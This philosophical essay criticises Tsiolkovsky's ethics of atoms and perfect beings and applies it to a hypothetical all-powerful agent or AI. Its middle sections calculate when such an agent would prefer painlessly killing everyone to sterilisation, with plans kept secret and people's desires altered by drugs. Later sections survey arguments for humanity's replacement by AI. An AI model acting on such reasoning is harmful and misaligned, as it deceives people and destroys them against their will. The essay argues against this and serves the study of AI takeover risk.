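Tsiolkovsky refused to wait millions of years for animals to evolve into rational beings, but redesigning them might end their suffering within a few generations. His argument from pain would then no longer favour extinction, leaving only his objection that animals lack reason.

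### Separate persons and successive lives

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. It is reasonable for someone to have a tooth drilled, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. A utilitarian reasons the same way about society and accepts one person's loss for another's larger gain, even though the person who loses gets nothing in return. Philosophers call this the objection from the separateness of persons, and it applies to Smart's ruler, the ruler who replaces everyone, and von Hartmann's majority.

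Tsiolkovsky argues that if all lives are successive lives of the same atoms, whoever loses now will gain later. Replacing a creature is then like drilling a tooth, causing pain now for a later benefit.

However, each atom has its own series of lives. An atom in a sterilised woman or a dead wolf does not feel what happens to an atom in a perfect being. Tsiolkovsky has therefore replaced the separateness of persons with the separateness of atoms. Von Hartmann avoids this difficulty because he believes there is only one subject. Tsiolkovsky can say only that all atoms have the same prospects in the long run, which does not make their separate lives a single life.

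It is also doubtful that a future life compensates an atom that remembers nothing. McMahan argues that the strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on how good the benefit will be and how closely her present mind is connected with the mind that will enjoy it. He accepts that even a very thin connection can matter, and uses an example from Bernard Williams. Suppose you know that over the next hour someone will erase all your memories, beliefs and desires while your brain stays conscious, and that torture will follow. It seems rational to fear the torture.

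Williams's example suggests that a subject can survive the loss of its whole character, which might support Tsiolkovsky's view. But the same brain stays conscious throughout that example, whereas an atom leaves one brain and enters another, perhaps millions of years later. Even the thin connection McMahan relies on is therefore missing.

Tsiolkovsky's best support here probably comes from Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that personal identity is less deep than most people think, and that the boundaries between lives may therefore matter less. But the unity within a life may then matter less too. This makes it less obvious that even the man at the dentist is fully compensated by what he feels ten years later, and Tsiolkovsky needs compensation to work across much larger gaps than that.

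Even if Tsiolkovsky is right that the same subject gets the benefit, the killing would still require consent. A dentist may not tie down an adult who refuses treatment, even one who will be glad of it afterwards. The theory of successive lives would at most make the ruler's killing forced treatment rather than a sacrifice of some people for others, and forced treatment is also wrong. Only the person can consent, because the atom, according to Tsiolkovsky, has no reason or memory of its own. Neither Smart's ruler nor von Hartmann's majority waits for everyone to agree.

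Animals cannot consent either, so somebody has to decide for them. A vet can defend putting down an injured dog as best for the dog, but Tsiolkovsky's only defence for sterilising a healthy dog is that it is best for the matter that would have formed its puppies.

Tsiolkovsky's theory is weakest in accounting for the value of a life that already exists. McMahan compares saving a woman of 20, who will then live to 80, with creating a new person who will live to 60. Either choice adds 60 years of good life, but McMahan finds it hard to believe that the reason to create the new person is as strong as the reason to save the woman. Tsiolkovsky estimated that a body replaces its matter about once every three months. In his theory, nobody loses 60 years if the woman dies at 20, because the atoms now in her brain miss about three months there, and the atoms that would have replaced them spend their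 three months somewhere else.

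## What a powerful agent would do with this ethics

Tsiolkovsky published his ethics in booklets that hardly anyone read, so its mistakes hurt nobody. They would matter far more if an agent as powerful as Smart's ruler followed this ethics. The agent could be a world government, one of Tsiolkovsky's perfect beings or a machine, as long as it can do whatever it decides and nobody can stop it.

### The instructions

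In his notes of June 1934, Tsiolkovsky states the aim: "there must be nothing unconscious, imperfect and no suffering in nature". Reason should achieve this by ending the pains of evolution and filling the universe with perfect beings. His other essays add limits, but each leaves an important decision to the agent.

| Instruction | What the agent has to decide |
|---|---|
| Let nothing imperfect remain | Which creatures are imperfect |
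| Cause no torment, "as far as possible" | How much time or certainty to give up to avoid pain |
| Look after the weak and imperfect while they live | Whether this includes curing old age |
| Spare a few promising worlds | What counts as promising, and when the trial is over |

An agent that used the list in "The Rights of Matter" would stop some people from having children. One that used Tsiolkovsky's final standard would stop everyone from having children, because no living person meets it. He thought it would take a billion years for everything like present-day humanity to disappear, but he gives no reason why an agent that could bring this about this century should wait.

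The exemption for promising worlds would not protect people for long either. The higher beings spare the Earth because they hope it will produce something better than themselves. An agent that arose on Earth and surpassed humanity might reasonably conclude that it was the being they had hoped for, and that there was no longer any reason to spare people.

### An agent that may only sterilise

Suppose the agent may use only painless sterilisation, and may not kill anyone or cause any suffering, whatever it would gain by doing so. It judges all 8.2 billion people alive today to be imperfect and makes them infertile overnight.

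At present death rates, roughly three billion people would be left after 50 years, none of them younger than 50. The last would die after about 120 years. Long before then, the agent would have to grow most of the food and do most of the nursing. Tsiolkovsky's rules require it to look after everyone, so people would probably be comfortable.

However, many of them would be miserable about having no children. Tsiolkovsky denied that childlessness is a torment, but a strict agent could not take his word for it. It could not sterilise anyone who would suffer from it, so humanity would survive. Or it could make people stop wanting children, perhaps with a drug. The instructions allow this, because they rule out pain but do not require consent. A strict ban on suffering can therefore give a powerful agent a reason to change what people want.

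Medicine creates another conflict. Under this ethics, imperfect people have a right to the help of the strong and to a natural death. If the agent can cure dementia and heart disease but refuses to, it leaves people to suffer. But if it cures everything that old people die of, they may live for thousands of years, and imperfect life will not disappear.

The agent could escape both difficulties by improving the people who already exist, much as Pearce would redesign animals. If it could repair bodies and minds within a few years, no imperfect life would remain, and no population would have died out. If the reason for extinction is to end suffering, that reason gets weaker as the agent gets more powerful.

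### An agent that may weigh pain against speed

Now suppose that the agent reads "as far as possible" as permission to weigh the suffering it causes against the suffering that delay allows. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Sterilising them would allow about 40 years of ordinary suffering per person. If the agent instead kills everyone in one day, and that day is k times worse than an ordinary one, the killing involves less suffering when

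k / 365 < 40

This holds for any k below about 15,000. The agent would prefer killing everyone even if the day were 10,000 times worse than usual.

One could try to make the agent more scrupulous by telling it to count suffering it causes as w times worse than suffering it allows. The condition then becomes

w · k / 365 < 40

With w at 1,000, the agent still prefers killing as long as the day is no more than about 14 times worse than usual. If it can kill everyone painlessly in their sleep, k is zero and w has no effect. The limit therefore restrains a clumsy agent more than a highly capable one.

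A complete ban on causing pain would not protect people from the strict agent, because it would still allow painless killing. Only the separate ban on killing protects them, and Tsiolkovsky's theory of the atom does not support that ban.

The weighing agent would also have a reason to keep its plans secret, since a warning would cause fear, which is a form of suffering. Present-day people would all die on the same day, probably without knowing why, and perfect beings would take their place.

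Tsiolkovsky forbade killing people. He also gave animals a right not to die violently, but he suspended it when people had no gentle method. The visitors he described in 1935 clear whole planets within days, and he thought that we are as far below such beings as the lower animals are below us. An agent could therefore cite him to defend applying his rules for wolves to people.

### A bad aim carried out faithfully

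Writers have long worried that a powerful machine might pursue an aim its makers had stated badly. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, whose main goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

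The strict agent has understood what Tsiolkovsky wanted and done it. He wanted a world of perfect beings in which imperfect people had lived comfortably and died out, so the result would probably not horrify him. The paperclip maker, by contrast, does what its instructions literally require, and the result would horrify whoever wrote them.

The weighing agent misreads Tsiolkovsky by treating his ban on killing people as one consideration among others, but it understands his aim correctly. If Tsiolkovsky corrected the mistake, humanity would still disappear, but more slowly, and people would be better cared for in the meantime.

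The two kinds of failure need different remedies. An agent that may have misread its instructions can ask the person who wrote them what he meant, and stop if he objects. That would not help if his aim is bad, because understanding his wishes better would only make the agent better at carrying them out. Bostrom also described a danger closer to this one, in which a superintelligence creates a world that people now think desirable but that turns out to be a false utopia, with something essential permanently lost.

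Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks whether extinction caused by a "value-misaligned" superintelligence would be bad, and calls the question "deceptively complex". Part of the complexity is that we must also ask whose values the machine doesn't share. The strict agent shares Tsiolkovsky's values but is misaligned with almost everyone else's, so aligning it more closely with his would not help them.

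### If the atoms feel nothing

Both agents rely on the claim that removing a creature does not harm whatever was feeling in it. This claim holds only if the atom is what feels and its separate lives join into one. Tsiolkovsky's arguments for both conditions are weak.

If the claim is false, no atom gains anything when people disappear. The strict agent has stopped them from having children, and the weighing agent has killed more than eight billion people without compensating any of them. Preventing suffering could still be a reason to act, but the agent could no longer assume that nobody loses anything.

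In *Love for Oneself* (1928), Tsiolkovsky distinguishes exact sciences, such as physics and chemistry, from "doubtful" ones. He counts philosophy as doubtful because different minds answer its questions differently, and he says all the answers may be wrong. In "Earthly Ethics" he claims to rely only on mathematics and the natural sciences. But no measurement shows that a hydrogen atom can suffer, so this part of his ethics is doubtful by his own classification.

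The people affected could hardly persuade the agent of this. In the same 1928 booklet, Tsiolkovsky says that nearly everyone believes the grossest superstitions, among which he includes taking Communion, and he compares such believers to the insane. He wants others to treat them with mercy and teach them patiently. But an agent that shared his view could treat every objection as a symptom of delusion, and even a unanimous human vote against its plan as evidence of how imperfect people are.

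Under an ordinary bad government, people can hope to outlive the ruler, leave the country or rebel. The strict agent would at least have some time to change its mind. If the sterilisation were reversible, it would have about 50 years to restore people's fertility before the youngest women were too old to have children. After that, producing a new generation would require frozen embryos and somebody to bring up the children. The weighing agent would have one day to change its mind, or no time if it killed everyone at once.

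The philosopher William MacAskill uses "value lock-in" for an event after which one set of values lasts for an extremely long time. *Uncommon Tasks*, an essay in The Latecomer comparing Russian cosmism with concern for the distant future, reports that he puts the chance of this ever happening above 80 per cent, and of it happening this century above 10 per cent. The essay criticises him for not explaining how he calculates these figures, so they are best taken as a measure of his concern. Extinction would be an extreme form of lock-in, because the agent could not bring back the people it had removed if it later changed its values.

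### The rule his own warning implies

Tsiolkovsky knew he might be wrong. In the 1928 booklet he said his conclusions "will probably be incomplete, even erroneous", but he asked what else we could do, since we lack the science of a thousand or a million years from now. In 1934 he expected future science to reach quite new conclusions, and said nobody could base anything on it yet.

This is sensible advice for someone who has to decide now, such as a doctor with a dying patient. It was also reasonable for a man who wanted to publish his ideas, because others could point out his mistakes. But nobody has to remove humanity by a particular date, and removing it would leave no one to correct the mistake.

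One can estimate how much doubt would justify waiting. Suppose that the Earth's creatures would otherwise go on suffering for five million years, and that 1,000 years of study would show whether removing them is right. Let q be the chance that it is wrong, and assume that doing it wrongly would be as bad as doing it rightly would be good. Waiting is better when

q / (1 − q) > 1,000 / 5,000,000

The agent should therefore wait if it thinks its chance of being wrong is more than about 1 in 5,000. Tsiolkovsky expected animals to disappear from the Earth within 100,000 years anyway, and using that figure instead raises the threshold to about 1 in 100. He said his conclusions were probably wrong or incomplete, which suggests a chance of error far above either threshold.

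Tsiolkovsky came close to stating a suitable rule himself in *Cosmic Philosophy*, in May 1935. He observes that people pray for their dead relatives just in case, although this is pointless according to science, and defends them on the grounds that "if we are wrong, there is no great harm from such mistakes". This reason excuses acting on a doubtful belief only when a mistake would do little harm. It covers a useless prayer, which takes a few minutes, but not ending humanity, because hardly any mistake could do more harm than ending it needlessly.

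An agent that followed this rule could still do much of what Tsiolkovsky wanted. It could feed people, treat their illnesses, stop the slaughter of farm animals and help people who do not want children avoid having them. These things would be worth doing even if atoms felt nothing. The agent would not kill people or sterilise anyone against their will while it had serious doubts about his theory.

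MacAskill similarly recommends a "long reflection", in which people spend many centuries working out what they value before they settle the stars or do anything else irreversible. *Epistle to the successor*, an open letter to a future AI, appeals to the AI's own interests. It argues that the AI will learn much more and may discover new reasons to value humanity. Bringing back an ecosystem it had destroyed would probably take a lot of resources even if it were possible, so keeping the original preserves the AI's options.

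People and animals go on suffering while the agent waits. The agent could relieve some of that suffering at once, but probably not all of it without changing nature drastically. The rule's more serious weakness is that it restrains only an agent that doubts itself. If the agent is certain of Tsiolkovsky's theory, q is zero and it has no reason to wait. Tsiolkovsky himself wrote in one year that his conclusions were probably wrong and in another that his logic was irrefutable, so it would be unwise to rely on the agent remembering the first statement.

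### Artificial successors

No author seems to have connected Tsiolkovsky himself with the risks of AI, but some have connected AI with Russian cosmism, the movement to which others later assigned him. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, summarises an argument made with the AI researcher Timnit Gebru that the race to build human-level AI grew out of a group of related beliefs with roots in Russian cosmism and twentieth-century eugenics. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label "TESCREAL" is informative, and describes the "cosmism" in it as almost the same as extropianism, a recent movement for settling space and creating new kinds of minds.

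Neither argument shows that Tsiolkovsky influenced anyone who builds AI. The Latecomer's essay is mostly about Fedorov and mentions Tsiolkovsky only in passing, as Fedorov's student, which he probably was not. The comparison with AI is therefore an analogy, but it is useful because some people now propose that humanity should make way for better artificial minds.

The most careful version comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues roughly as follows:

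1. People will be able to create artificial minds with all the morally important features of natural ones, but without human illnesses and vices.
2. If we can greatly improve future lives at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will live.
3. The land, energy and materials that human lives require could support artificial beings with much better lives.
4. Humanity should therefore arrange its own extinction and leave these resources to them.

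Shiller supports the second step by noting that most people think it wrong to ruin the future for a small present gain, even when this affects who will exist. He finds it hard to see why failing to improve the future is so different. But whether we pollute or conserve, there will still be people in the future. Someone who accepts a duty to leave her descendants a better planet can still deny that she has a duty to have no descendants, and for many people having none would be more than a small sacrifice.

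He also considers the objection that we could improve human beings instead. He replies that starting from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that evolution did not design for repair, and that improved people would still need a great deal of food and space. Those needs could give the strict agent a reason to prefer extinction even if people no longer suffered.

Shiller's limits are much stronger than Tsiolkovsky's. He rules out forcing the change on people, wants humanity to shrink gradually, and would let anyone who wants natural children have them. He would accept small human communities for the sake of diversity. He also says his argument can be read as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. An agent that obeyed these limits could offer people artificial heirs, but humanity would disappear only if nearly everyone freely chose to have no children.

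Animals would not have this protection. Shiller says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures, since this would end the suffering in nature. Animals cannot consent to this or to Tsiolkovsky's plan.

Shiller does not need immortal atoms, because he never claims that the people being replaced will live again. But he too depends on a doubtful claim about what can feel. He thinks artificial neurons could produce beings that act as we do, but admits it is debatable whether such beings would have experiences. If they would not, his plan would replace imperfect lives with beings that feel nothing.

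Some computer scientists express fewer reservations. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, as saying that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it. If succession is inevitable, resisting it would be futile, but the outcome could still be bad.

By 2026 the dispute had reached the general press. In May, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported on an invitation-only symposium about a "Worthy Successor", the idea that humanity should create an AI fit to take over from it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that AI could be "just a tool for us".

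*Alignment and succession*, an essay opposing this idea, distinguishes the question of whether AIs should make the decisions about the future from the question of whether a universe containing only AIs could be as good as one with people in it. Tsiolkovsky took similar positions on both, though his perfect beings were living creatures. He put the wisest in charge and wanted higher beings to replace us. In 1928 he promised that if minds greater than ours ever came to our aid, "then we will listen to them".

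The essay argues that people cannot define what they value precisely enough to let a machine maximise it. If they choose complexity, for example, the most complex thing by one standard definition is random noise. Tsiolkovsky's ethics has the same problem, since the average life of an atom is best in a universe with a single supremely happy inhabitant. The essay also rejects a "cosmo-eugenicist attitude" and says people may defend their existence without proving it is the best use of their atoms.

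The essay's readers raised good objections. One pointed out that an AI could also claim its territory without justifying itself, and that the essay gives no reason why it should not. Another asked what would follow if keeping humans in control caused AIs an enormous amount of suffering. This is a serious question if AIs can suffer. Their suffering would be a reason to treat them well and not to create them carelessly, but it would take much more to show that people should disappear.

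Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suggests that the idea might spread whether or not it is true, because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful and believing that replacement is desirable or heroic relieves the pain. Tsiolkovsky also offered comfort, calling his conclusions a "healing balm" in 1934. A comforting belief may still be true, but the comfort is a reason to check the arguments for it more carefully.

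Another of the essay's readers feels no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and does not expect either to be closer to his present values. Tsiolkovsky could have told him that his atoms would one day belong to such beings. Even without that promise, the reader can choose to have no children and welcome artificial heirs. Other people can choose differently, though neither of Tsiolkovsky's agents would have to let them.
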